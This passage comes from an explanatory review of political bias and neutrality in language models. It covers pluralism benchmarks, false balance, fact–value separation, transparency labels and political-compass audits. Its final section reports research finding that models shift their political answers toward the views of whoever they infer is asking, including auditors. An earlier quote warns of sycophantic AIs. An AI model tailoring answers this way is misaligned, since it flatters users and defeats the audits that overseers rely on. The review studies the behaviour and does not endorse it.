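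This comparison rests on seven models and 15 questions. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in three, and two rank correlations were weaker, at −0.32 and −0.24. The result fits the claim that neutrality and coverage differ, but it doesn't show that a developer has to sacrifice one for the other. The researchers also note that Llama 4, which Meta describes as less politically slanted than Llama 3.3, covered slightly fewer viewpoints (0.38 against 0.40). That difference is well within the margin of error.

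### Training a model to cover more

Modular Pluralism, by Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to build a pluralistic system. It pairs a main model with several smaller ones, each trained on writing from a different community. As *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes, the main model can summarise what the community models write, select the most relevant of those models, or combine the probabilities they assign to each answer. Summarising serves Overton pluralism. The drawback is that every answer requires running several models.

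Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained single models to do the same job without being asked for several views. They started from a collection of social situations, each with at least five distinct perspectives. During training, the model wrote several responses to each situation, and each response listed perspectives and then summarised them for the reader. A scoring system gave each response points for three things:

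- *Coverage*, worth up to 1.5 points: the share of the reference perspectives that the list matched. Each listed perspective could match only one reference, so a vague sentence couldn't count several times.
- *Uniqueness*, worth up to 0.3 points: the share of the listed perspectives that were distinct from one another.
- *Format*, worth up to 0.2 points: whether the response followed the required layout.

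Training then pushed the model towards the responses that had scored above the average for their situation.

Despite their small weight, the uniqueness points stabilised response length and did not reduce coverage. Without them, responses kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, because a longer list had more chances to match a reference.

On held-out situations from the same collection, another program estimated how far each response expressed the reference perspectives. With training, the score of Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B rose from 21.0 to 47.2 out of 100. The same model reached only 27.3 when simply asked for multiple perspectives. Modular Pluralism scored 39.2, as did OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 when asked for multiple perspectives. GPT-5.4 also rated answers on qualities such as clarity and depth, and it gave the trained Qwen3-8B's answers a higher score than its own,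 4.73 to 4.58.

These results overstate how well the method works, because the training and test perspectives came from one source. A language model wrote most of them and people reviewed them, so a trained model may partly have learned what counts as a perspective in that collection. Gains were smaller on OvertonBench, which is a more independent check. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.43, up from 0.34 before training when explicitly asked for multiple perspectives. Modular Pluralism scored 0.39, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 when given such a request. All four models that Fu and colleagues trained improved, so the gains are unlikely to be a fluke.

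However, Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the ratings for these answers, and no participants rated them. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared a similar judge with participants, it ranked models well (a correlation of 0.88) but overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10, slightly more than Qwen3-8B's whole gain. Nobody has yet shown that people with neglected views feel better represented by the trained models.

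### Long answers and rare views

Covering more views usually makes an answer longer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a suggestion that ordinary post-training is already compatible with Overton pluralism, because longer conversational answers tend to present a few perspectives. OvertonBench's questions averaged just under eight viewpoints, so a score of 0.39 amounts to about three of them, which is roughly consistent with "a few".

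Extra length helps only up to a point. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured answers against a debater's list of arguments and found that coverage rose with the word limit for all eight of their models. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the arguments. The models averaged between 280 and 881 words at that limit, and only 181 to 441 with no limit. On some questions, complete coverage would be hard to read at any of these lengths. OvertonBench found 19 viewpoints on the firing of government workers, which would leave about 21 words for each in a 400-word answer.

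Whether a reader needs all 19 depends on what counts as a viewpoint, and the benchmark sometimes counts a single participant as one. About 60 people answered each question. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1 covered four of nine viewpoints, for an above-average score of 0.44, but its weighted score was only 0.066. That corresponds to about four people, so each viewpoint it covered belonged to one participant. The two viewpoints Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered also belonged to one participant each. Such a participant may hold a view that many others share, but a sample of 60 is too small to distinguish a neglected minority from someone with unusual voting habits.

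The weighted score avoids this problem, but it can be high even when a model leaves out most viewpoints. On conversion therapy for gay people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of 13 viewpoints and still had a weighted score of 0.82, because one group was so large. A developer who aimed only for a high weighted score could ignore nearly every minority view, which is what Overton pluralism is supposed to prevent. The researchers report both scores, which helps, but a minimum group size would help more.

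Rare views may also need special attention in training. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared English-language book reviews by people with reviews by five models. Some models came close to covering the full range of perspectives across many reviews, but rarer perspectives were still underrepresented. Book reviews are very different from explanations of abortion or immigration, so this evidence is only suggestive.

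A list that includes every view can still favour one side. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan describe the unequal framing of viewpoints as a known failure of pluralistic answers, citing *A Roadmap to Impactful Pluralistic Alignment Research* (2026) by Poole-Dayan, Fisher and colleagues. They treat coverage as one part of argument salience, the emphasis that an answer gives each argument. OvertonBench detects some unequal framing, since people whose view gets only a grudging half-sentence are unlikely to rate the answer 4. But an answer could still pass if it satisfied every group while giving one group's view the opening and the most space. The reward that Fu and colleagues used has a bigger gap. It scores coverage only in the list of perspectives, so the summary written for the reader could dwell on one of them without lowering the reward.

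### Who decides what is reasonable

Any measure of coverage depends on the list of views it uses, and researchers build that list in different ways. Poole-Dayan and colleagues survey the public. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) combines structured debates from the website Kialo with discussions on Reddit, and *DOCKET* (2026) uses the comments that people and organisations submit on proposed US federal rules. Those comments include technical objections from groups that a model's designers might never think of. A general survey would probably miss these objections, but people who comment on federal rules are not typical of the public.

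A list of reasonable views from one country may not suit another. The gun-control question mentions the Second Amendment, and every participant lived in the United States. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed research available by mid-October 2026 and found only four works on Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four measured coverage against a whole population, not by country or subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani propose that anyone who claims a model is pluralistic should say whose views set the standard. This would disclose the choice of standard but wouldn't settle who should make it.

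Proponents also insist that counting viewpoints isn't enough, because a model can produce a diverse list of positions that nobody in the relevant population holds. Someone has to check that people support each view or can defend it. *PERSPECTRA* found that models tend to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a set of arguments contains, so a model trained to cover more views could present three wordings of one opinion as three opinions.

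The hardest cases are views that are popular but poorly supported. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, an answer can be reasonable because a large part of the population agrees with it, even if there is no evidence for it. They accept that a badly drawn Overton window could lead to false balance, and suggest that a model state how much support or certainty each answer has, which they say current models struggle to do. OvertonBench mostly avoids the issue because its designers chose questions that facts alone can't settle. But many real questions mix values with facts. Someone who asks whether to abolish the death penalty may also want to know whether it deters murder, which an opinion poll can't determine.

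## The case for putting accuracy before balance

Some contested topics include factual questions on which the evidence strongly favors one answer. Someone who asks about climate policy may want to know what is warming the planet, and someone who asks about school vaccination rules may want to know whether vaccines cause autism. People who put accuracy first argue that a model should state that answer plainly, even if one political side dislikes it.

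False balance is a form of framing that can mislead readers even when every sentence is true. An answer could accurately summarise the views of climate scientists in one paragraph and those of a sceptic in the next. A reader who can't check the science would reasonably infer from the equal space that experts are evenly divided.

### False balance in the news

The best-known evidence comes from newspapers. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 articles on global warming from four leading US newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming, 53% gave "roughly equal attention" to the view that they were and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, and the Boykoffs judged this coverage closest to the science. By their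 standard, an accurate article could mention the dissenters as long as it gave them the right weight.

Most coverage in 1988 and 1989 emphasised the human contribution. Balanced accounts became the majority from 1990, the year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, published its first report. The Boykoffs attribute the change to the issue becoming more political and to a small group of sceptics who became regular sources.

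A count of articles can't show what readers believed. The blog Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) objected that US surveys had repeatedly found strong public acceptance of the consensus, regardless of what newspapers printed. Experiments are better evidence on this point.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed 393 US participants one of four statements about economics. Everyone saw a table showing what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or was uncertain. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. The paired comments made participants perceive less agreement among the experts on the two statements that most of the panel accepted, but made little difference on the two that divided the panel. On the high-consensus issues, readers of the comments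 were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide policy. The effects were modest, but they appeared even though the exact figures were on the same screen.

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested a falsely balanced news article on 714 US adults. People who read no article estimated scientific agreement on human-caused warming at 68.9% on average (the true figure is about 97%). Those who read the article estimated it at 63.5%. This difference only just reached statistical significance, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their own acceptance of climate change. A third group, who read that 97% of climate scientists agree before reading the same article, estimated agreement at 86.1% on average.

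The two experiments suggest that a model should state early what share of experts hold each view, though this may not fully cancel the effect of quoting one expert from each side. Cook and colleagues had no group that read only the consensus statement, so their study doesn't show how much the article weakened the statement's effect.

Current models may not be especially prone to false balance on settled science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who voiced scepticism about science, and none retreated into false balance. In the Llama model, language asserting the consensus roughly tripled. However, training models for neutrality can make them leave out information. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), one method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers greatly reduced bias in two small, older models that were answering from politically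 slanted sources, but it also cut their coverage by 21.9 and 33.4 percentage points.

### Separating facts from values

The remedy is to split a question into its factual and value parts, answer the factual part from the evidence, and lay out the main positions on the value part. This idea has support across the political spectrum. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants AI systems to be accurate on facts while "maintaining neutrality on lawful normative views".

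One factual part of the question "Should the United States raise its federal minimum wage?" is whether a rise would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. This was one of Koehler's four statements. Of the economists on the panel, 38% agreed, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. One wrote that unemployment among low-skilled workers was already high, a sign that wages were too high. Another wrote that the evidence "pretty decisively shows no employment effect". On these figures, an accurate answer would say that economists are split, but the survey is more than a decade old, so a model answering today should look for newer research.

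The value part remains even if the economists come to agree. People differ on how to weigh higher pay for many workers against lost jobs for a few, and on whether the government should set wages at all. An answer built this way might read:

> Economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage would put many low-skilled workers out of work. The effect probably depends on the size of the rise and on local wages. If some jobs would be lost, whether the rise is worth it depends on how you weigh those losses against better pay for the workers who keep their jobs. Supporters say that nobody who works full time should be poor. Opponents say that the least skilled would suffer, and some think that wages should be left to workers and employers.

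The same method gives a more lopsided result on carbon taxes. Of the same panel, 93% agreed that a tax on the carbon content of fuels would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. Giving each side of that question a paragraph would mislead readers. But the finding concerns only cost, and doesn't settle how fast to cut emissions or who should pay.

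Putting accuracy first can therefore produce a balanced answer, a one-sided answer or an admission that nobody knows. The National Research Council's verdict on deterrence and the death penalty calls for such an admission. But questions of fact can't always be separated from questions of value. For example, deciding how many lost jobs justify the phrase "noticeably harder" is partly a judgement about how much those losses matter.

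### Arguments for conquest

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test that included the question of whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Google's Gemini gave arguments on both sides. No other model offered an argument for conquest.

Part of the question is factual. The United Nations Charter, which the United States has ratified, prohibits the use of force against another state's territory, so an accurate answer would say that such a conquest would be illegal. But someone could accept this and still put national interest above international law. The remaining disagreement is about values, and under the method, a model should lay out the positions on such disagreements. Read literally, the method supports what Gemini did.

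Most people who object to Gemini's answer rely on a further principle, that some moral questions are also settled. Anthropic's exception for moral consensus rests on the same principle. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) gives a reason for such a limit on balance: giving every opinion an equal chance could extend to defenses of Nazism.

Gemini's answer is also partly defensible, because a reader may want to know why anyone would favour conquest, and explaining an argument isn't the same as endorsing it. The fault is more likely to be how much weight an answer gives the argument. A good answer could describe the case for conquest while making clear that conquest would break international law and mean killing people for their resources. The Post's instructions allowed only 30 words, which leaves little room to do both.

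The case also shows a problem with scoring models on balance. The Post recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. Under such a system, an answer that only opposed wars of conquest would presumably count as one-sided.

### Do true statements lean left?

If the facts in a dispute favour one side, an accurate answer may look slanted. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) goes much further, arguing that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Hagendorff writes that a model that gave equal weight to fringe claims about climate or vaccines would look more neutral, "but at the cost of honesty".

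The experiment cited for this claim is by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They studied reward models, which score answers during post-training, and worked in three steps:

1. They took three sizes of Pythia, an openly available language model, and four collections of true and false statements. The collections covered facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions designed to draw out false answers, and simple facts that other models had generated.
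2. They trained each size of model on each collection to score true statements above false ones. A typical falsehood was that Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun.
3. They had the resulting reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, the left-leaning statements received the higher average score. Larger models usually leaned further.

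The idea that models lean left because the facts favour left-leaning positions fits the results by topic poorly. The lean was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, where the scientific consensus is far stronger, and the models preferred the right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. Some of the test pairs do contain factual claims. On clean energy, for instance, the left-leaning statement predicts new jobs and the right-leaning one says that subsidies distort the market. But the pair on abortion contrasts a woman's right to choose with the view that abortion takes a human life, and facts alone can't settle that disagreement.

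The lean might also have come from political content in the truth collections. Fulay and colleagues found such content in about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also checked whether true statements and left-leaning ones shared a style, such as fewer negative words. A simple model based only on short runs of words showed a similar lean on the generated facts, but no clear pattern on the other three collections.

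The remaining explanation is that a model may have learned from its pretraining text that scientific language and left-leaning positions tend to appear together, so that a reward for one raises the score of the other. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) makes an inherited lean more plausible. It found that the values of ten leading open reward models differed according to the language model they were built from. The differences persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on different base models with the same data. Fulay and colleagues trained only Pythia models, so their result could be partly specific to Pythia.

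Fulay and colleagues also had no comparison group of Pythia models trained on something unrelated to truth. This matters because *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training shifted models' scores on a political questionnaire, and that the political content of the training data made no difference to the outcome. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left in Fulay and colleagues' tests. Training on truth may therefore have had no special effect.

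No published study appears to have repeated the experiment directly. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the pattern by size. It found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties on a German voting-advice questionnaire, but it did not train any models on truth. The 2024 result is best read as an unexplained finding about small, old reward models, and it is weak evidence that honesty makes today's assistants lean left.

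Hagendorff's broader argument has a separate weakness, because it moves from facts to values. Honesty may require a model to reject a false claim about vaccines, but it doesn't require the model to rank fairness above loyalty or tradition. Hagendorff acknowledges that a conservative approach to training might emphasise community, authority and sacredness. Distinguishing facts from values doesn't settle which of these sets of values a model should have.

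### Who decides what is settled

Critics of the accuracy-first view ask who should decide which questions the evidence has settled. For language models, the companies that build them often decide. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* accused the Boykoffs of "making a case for censorship". The institute had a stake in the dispute because the Boykoffs had named it as an industry lobby group, but the concern doesn't depend on who raises it.

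The critics' best example comes from the Boykoffs' own study. Besides coverage of the causes of warming, the Boykoffs examined coverage of what to do about it, and found that 78% of relevant articles gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from voluntary to mandatory measures. They counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. Inkstain (2008) accepted that coverage of the science had a false-balance problem but criticised the study's "conflation of what the science says" with what ought to be done. The criticism is fair, because climate scientists can estimate the damage from a given amount of warming, but whether to prevent it by law depends on costs, freedoms and obligations to other countries and later generations. A model that deferred to scientists on both questions would be presenting their values as scientific findings.

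Expert consensus has sometimes been wrong. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades, and doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid before researchers traced most of them to a bacterium. Such errors are a reason for a model to say how strong the evidence is, who disputes it and why, but they don't justify giving both sides equal space. A reader who knows nothing else about a subject will be right more often by trusting the consensus than by treating the two sides as equally likely.

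The main limit on the accuracy-first view is that facts don't settle most of the questions researchers use to test models for slant. The Post's questions, which came from an earlier academic study, covered the electoral college, taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who worked on that study, told Schaul that most political questions, unlike questions about the speed of light, have no known true answer: "You have to take the facts, and then you have to add your values". In the Post's test, OpenAI's model endorsed replacing the electoral college with a national popular vote. Accuracy requires the model to describe correctly how each system works, but it can't justify the endorsement.

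## The case that no answer can be neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be fully neutral, in the sense of favouring no political viewpoint over another. They still want developers to approximate neutrality, and they propose eight ways to do so.

### Why neutrality is out of reach

Every answer leaves out some sides of a contested topic, even an answer meant to cover them all, because including every side would make it too long to read.

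A moderate view between left-leaning and right-leaning ones is still a position that people argue for and against. If a model recommended allowing abortion up to 15 weeks, its answer would conflict with the views of both people who want a ban and people who want a later limit.

Fisher and colleagues argue that even taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Their examples include international conflicts, in which a neutral stance often benefits the more powerful country. The ideal of neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone puts first. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because models learn from text and ratings that carry people's biases. And since chance affects each answer, a model that was neutral on average could still give a particular user a one-sided reply.

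These arguments are not equally strong. The argument about silence is hard to reconcile with their claim that outcomes are too uncertain for anyone to reliably judge neutrality by its consequences. If outcomes are that uncertain, it is also hard to know that silence always helps the stronger side. The argument about the middle applies to an answer that recommends a compromise, but much less to one that only describes who believes what. Selection is the hardest problem to avoid, because even a purely descriptive answer requires choosing whose beliefs to describe, and the right choice depends on where and when someone asks.

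### A centre that moves

Health care shows how much the country matters. In the United States, the government's basic role is in dispute. Daniller (2025), in *Most Americans say government has a responsibility to ensure health care coverage*, reports a Pew survey of 10,357 adults from November 2025. It found that 66% thought the federal government had this responsibility, including 90% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans (counting people who lean towards each party). The public divided further over what the government should do:

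- 35% wanted a single national insurance programme run by the government.
- 31% wanted a mix of private and government insurance.
- 26% wanted the government only to continue Medicare and Medicaid, which cover older people and the very poor.
- 7% wanted no government involvement.

Taylor and Dayan, in *Public satisfaction with the NHS and social care in 2025 (BSA)*, report that 89% of British adults thought the National Health Service should be free when people need it, and 81% thought it should be funded mainly through taxes. Opinion was more divided on spending, with 45% wanting to raise taxes and spend more on the service, 43% wanting to keep both at the same level, and 8% wanting to cut both.

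The two surveys asked different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. On a Gallup question that comes closer to a direct comparison, 46% of Americans preferred a government-run system like Canada's or Britain's and 49% preferred one based mostly on private insurance, according to Becker's ASC's *Most US adults see healthcare as government responsibility*.

Suppose someone asks a model, "Should the government provide health care for everyone?" An answer that gave equal space to a government system and to private insurance would match American opinion fairly well. In Britain, the same answer would present a widely accepted principle as evenly disputed and probably miss the argument over tax and spending. An answer written for Britain might take public funding for granted and discuss how much to spend, which would leave out the views of about half of Americans.

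The centre also moves over time. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who held the federal government responsible for health coverage fell from 69% in 2006 to 42% in 2013, and BenefitsPRO (2024) reported that it was back up to 62% in November 2024. British opinion has moved faster on the broader question of raising taxes to spend more on health, education and social benefits. Support fell 19 points in three years, to 36% in 2025, according to NatCen's *British Social Attitudes 43* (2026). A model trained on 2022 text about British opinion would now misplace the centre.

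OpenAI has said that, in its early results, the main axes of bias are consistent across regions. But these axes are types of fault, such as amplifying the slant of a question, and they could be the same everywhere even if a balanced answer in London differed from one in Chicago.

What models write when asked to be neutral shifts with the language of the prompt, though the shifts do not appear to follow local opinion. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, the model argued for a position, argued against it and wrote neutrally. A simple classifier then placed the neutral passages on a scale between that model's arguments for and against. The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell, and the choice of model for only 12%.

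This is weaker evidence for a moving centre than it seems. Only 12% of the total variation was systematic, and the rest was among the ten differently worded prompts within each combination. The shifts between languages matched differences in cultural values no better than chance, and some may come from the translations, since every model received the same translated phrases. An answer in Greek therefore doesn't necessarily reflect the centre of Greek opinion.

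### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Their eight techniques apply to a single answer, to a whole system or to all the systems in use:

| Applies to | Technique | What happens | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help, and refusing only one side's requests creates a slant |
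| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information but no direct answer | The reply may confuse users or hint at a view |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views may look credible |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the bias | The biased content can still influence people |
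| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable subjects alike | Answers ignore personal needs, and each one can still be biased |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | Users may see fewer opposing views |
| One system | System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings and their sources | Users may know about a bias and still be swayed |
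| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users face contradictory answers, and unsafe models may spread |

Even a bare fact can imply a view. If someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools, a model might avoid the question by replying that the current share is 30%. Fisher and colleagues point out that some readers would take this as an endorsement of 30%.

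The first three views of a good answer reappear here with some changes. Even-handedness is close to uniform neutrality, and Overton pluralism is nearly the same as reasonable pluralism. The accuracy-first view appears in a flowchart for choosing a technique, which gives a direct reply to questions with uncontested factual answers. A question about gun control gets several views, while "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers for a balanced overview. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a similar flowchart, built from interviews with senior experts, that ends in a verdict of "approximate neutrality". It treats neutrality as a property of the question and the answer together, so the same reply can be neutral as an answer to one question and slanted as an answer to another.

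Any flowchart for how models should answer needs someone to decide which questions are open. Fisher and colleagues tested ten models on questions that included 48 based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wanted direct answers to these because they thought the rights were not seriously disputed. GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8% of the time and presented several views 69% of the time. Whether Claude was wrong depends on whether those rights are settled, and Fisher and colleagues describe their preferred responses as subjective.

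Fisher and colleagues judge how close each of the eight techniques comes to true neutrality by rating its fairness, which they define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints. Output transparency, reflective neutrality and system transparency all fail this test. These three are better understood as ways of coping with a slant, and they include the two most popular practical proposals, disclosure and user choice.

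### How close an answer can get

The impossibility of perfect neutrality doesn't make all answers equally slanted. No map is perfectly accurate either, but some are much better than others. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured the differences by testing the equal-approval standard that Stray had proposed a year earlier. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on contested issues and had them rate answers without knowing which model had produced them. Across 20 issues, average approval of three kinds of answer from GPT-5.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

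| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging the trade-offs. This simple format nearly closed the gap, which is strong evidence that not all answers are equally biased.

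The study doesn't refute the argument from selection, though. It divided people into two sides on each issue, so it couldn't show whether a third position was missing. Both sides might also approve of an answer that omitted something neither had thought of. Equal approval also depends on the population, so the health care answer that Americans rated most equally might do badly in Britain. Stray and colleagues accept this, and consider it an advantage that researchers can apply the standard to any country's disputes.

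Some participants also rejected the idea that an answer should be balanced. One who read a balanced answer on school vouchers considered it biased to include the other side, and replied, "There are not two sides of this coin".

### Disclosing the values

If some slant will always remain, companies could at least disclose it. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor who studies technology and political polarisation, told Schaul that companies should make the values behind their models clear so that people know what they are using. Budak is concerned about more than party politics, because the data behind models tends to reflect the values of rich, educated, Western democracies.

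Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social policy, along with likely sources of bias in its training data and development team. Different countries and languages would have separate labels. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford researcher Andrew Hall wants developers to document when a model defaults to neutrality, when it states a conclusion as fact, and how they audited those choices.

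OpenAI already discloses its intentions by publishing the Model Spec. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) argues that publishing it lets people tell whether an answer they dislike is a mistake or a deliberate choice. But the Model Spec describes how a model should behave, while Budak's request and the nutrition label would also require companies to describe the values their models actually have.

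Disclosure helps only people who read and understand it, and a simple label could mislead them. In Stray and colleagues' study, Grok's default answers had an average gap of only 0.01, but they pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. Labeling Grok as balanced based on that average would be little help to someone asking about either subject. A developer's own description can also be wrong. The right-wing social network Gab says it built its model Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya mostly gave left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test.

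It is also unclear who should write the labels. Governments could make them compulsory, but Fisher and colleagues warn that a ruling party might demand labels that favoured it. Civil society groups would be more independent, but they have less money and little power to make companies comply.

### Letting users choose

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that no two people would ever see any one model as unbiased on every subject, according to New Atlas' *Mightier than the sword*. He said OpenAI would make the default as neutral as possible, but he thought the real solution was to give users more control. Society would agree on broad limits, and countries, institutions and individuals could have different versions within them. By January 2024, Altman expected answers to vary with users' values and possibly with their country, according to Axios' *Altman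 says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024).

If people can choose a model's slant, they may choose to hear only what they already believe. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) promised customisation but warned that too much of it could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". An article in City Journal similarly objects that politically skewed models would entrench echo chambers.

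Letting users choose a model's perspective can also broaden what they see, since a user could pick a model with opposing views to explore them. Probably only a minority would do this, but it suggests a sensible design in which users deliberately select a perspective, can always see which one they selected, and can easily switch. Users have no real choice when a model infers their politics and adapts to them without saying so.

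### Competing models

The remaining proposal is to let models with openly different viewpoints compete, as newspapers do. Arya is one attempt, and Truth Search, from Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, is another. Hall notes that in 1870 almost 90% of the urban American dailies that covered politics advertised their ties to a party. In the 20th century, newspapers increasingly competed on neutral facts as well. Hall thinks AI could develop either way, with many ideological models or a few large ones that try to appear neutral.

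Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* argues that building rival conservative models would further polarise an already split information system. Some partisan models may also have weaker safeguards. Blue Square Alliance, an advocacy group, reports that Gab's AI service could imitate more than 100 characters, including Adolf Hitler. Competition between models also does little to help people who use only one.

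Stray and colleagues reply that one source everyone trusts is better than several conflicting sources, each trusted by a different hostile camp. They don't object to AI built for advocacy, but they want some widely used models to remain broadly trusted. Their results suggest that such models could keep partisan users, because balanced answers lost, on average, less than 10% of the approval that people gave to answers from their own side. However, participants rated individual answers and did not choose between products. Some losses were also large, including 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on cutting police funding, and a partisan competitor would have the most to offer on those subjects.

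## Do models' answers lean to one side?

None of the four views of a good answer settles the factual question of whether models' answers now favour one side. Researchers first looked for a lean by giving models political questionnaires written for people. Later, researchers asked models for short answers, essays or news articles, which are closer to what users request. On American issues, both kinds of test usually find a lean to the left of centre, but estimates of its size differ. Results from other countries are less consistent.

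### The political compass

Researchers have used the Political Compass Test more than any other questionnaire. It is a website with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one, the respondent chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers give a model the statements one at a time and score its choices the same way.

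Many models won't pick an option unless the prompt forces them to. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. In January 2024 they gave the test in English to ten models, including versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, without forcing a choice. Four of the ten never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave none for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 argued both sides and only six were refusals, so forcing a choice often replaced a two-sided answer with a one-sided one.

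Small changes in wording also changed the results. Röttger and colleagues rephrased the opening question in ten ways, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5's position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions on the same compass. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". When the researchers asked for blog posts and opinion pieces instead, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 23. About two-thirds of the switches on economic statements were from left to right.

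Although their exact placements were unreliable, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass through all the rewordings of the multiple-choice test.

People who still use the compass rely on that consistency of direction. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the test because it allows large-scale comparison, though it acknowledges that a forced choice misses much of what a model would write freely. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues gave 26 models three questionnaires, ten times each. About 96% of the models landed in the left-libertarian quarter and none landed on the right. Differences between models accounted for roughly 90% or more of the variation in scores. But each repeat used the same standard prompt, so this shows that chance has little effect on the scores, not whether different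 wording would change them.

The same study found that the compass's social scale is misnamed, at least for models. Scores on it had almost no correlation (0.05) with another questionnaire's measure of support for authority, but a fairly strong negative correlation (−0.64) with that questionnaire's measure of cultural progressivism. A model that scores as "libertarian" may be giving progressive answers about culture rather than opposing authority.

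### Who the model thinks is asking

A model's score may depend partly on who it infers is testing it. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. All six leaned left on the compass and on a second questionnaire. On 1,540 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 57% to 63% of the time.

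The researchers then took the 500 questions that divided the parties most and added a sentence to each in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. An asker who claimed to be a progressive Democrat moved the answers much less, and one who claimed to be a university researcher hardly moved them at all. When asked to describe the person asking the questions without an added sentence, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. In a separate check on 30 questions, they said 75% of the time that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer.

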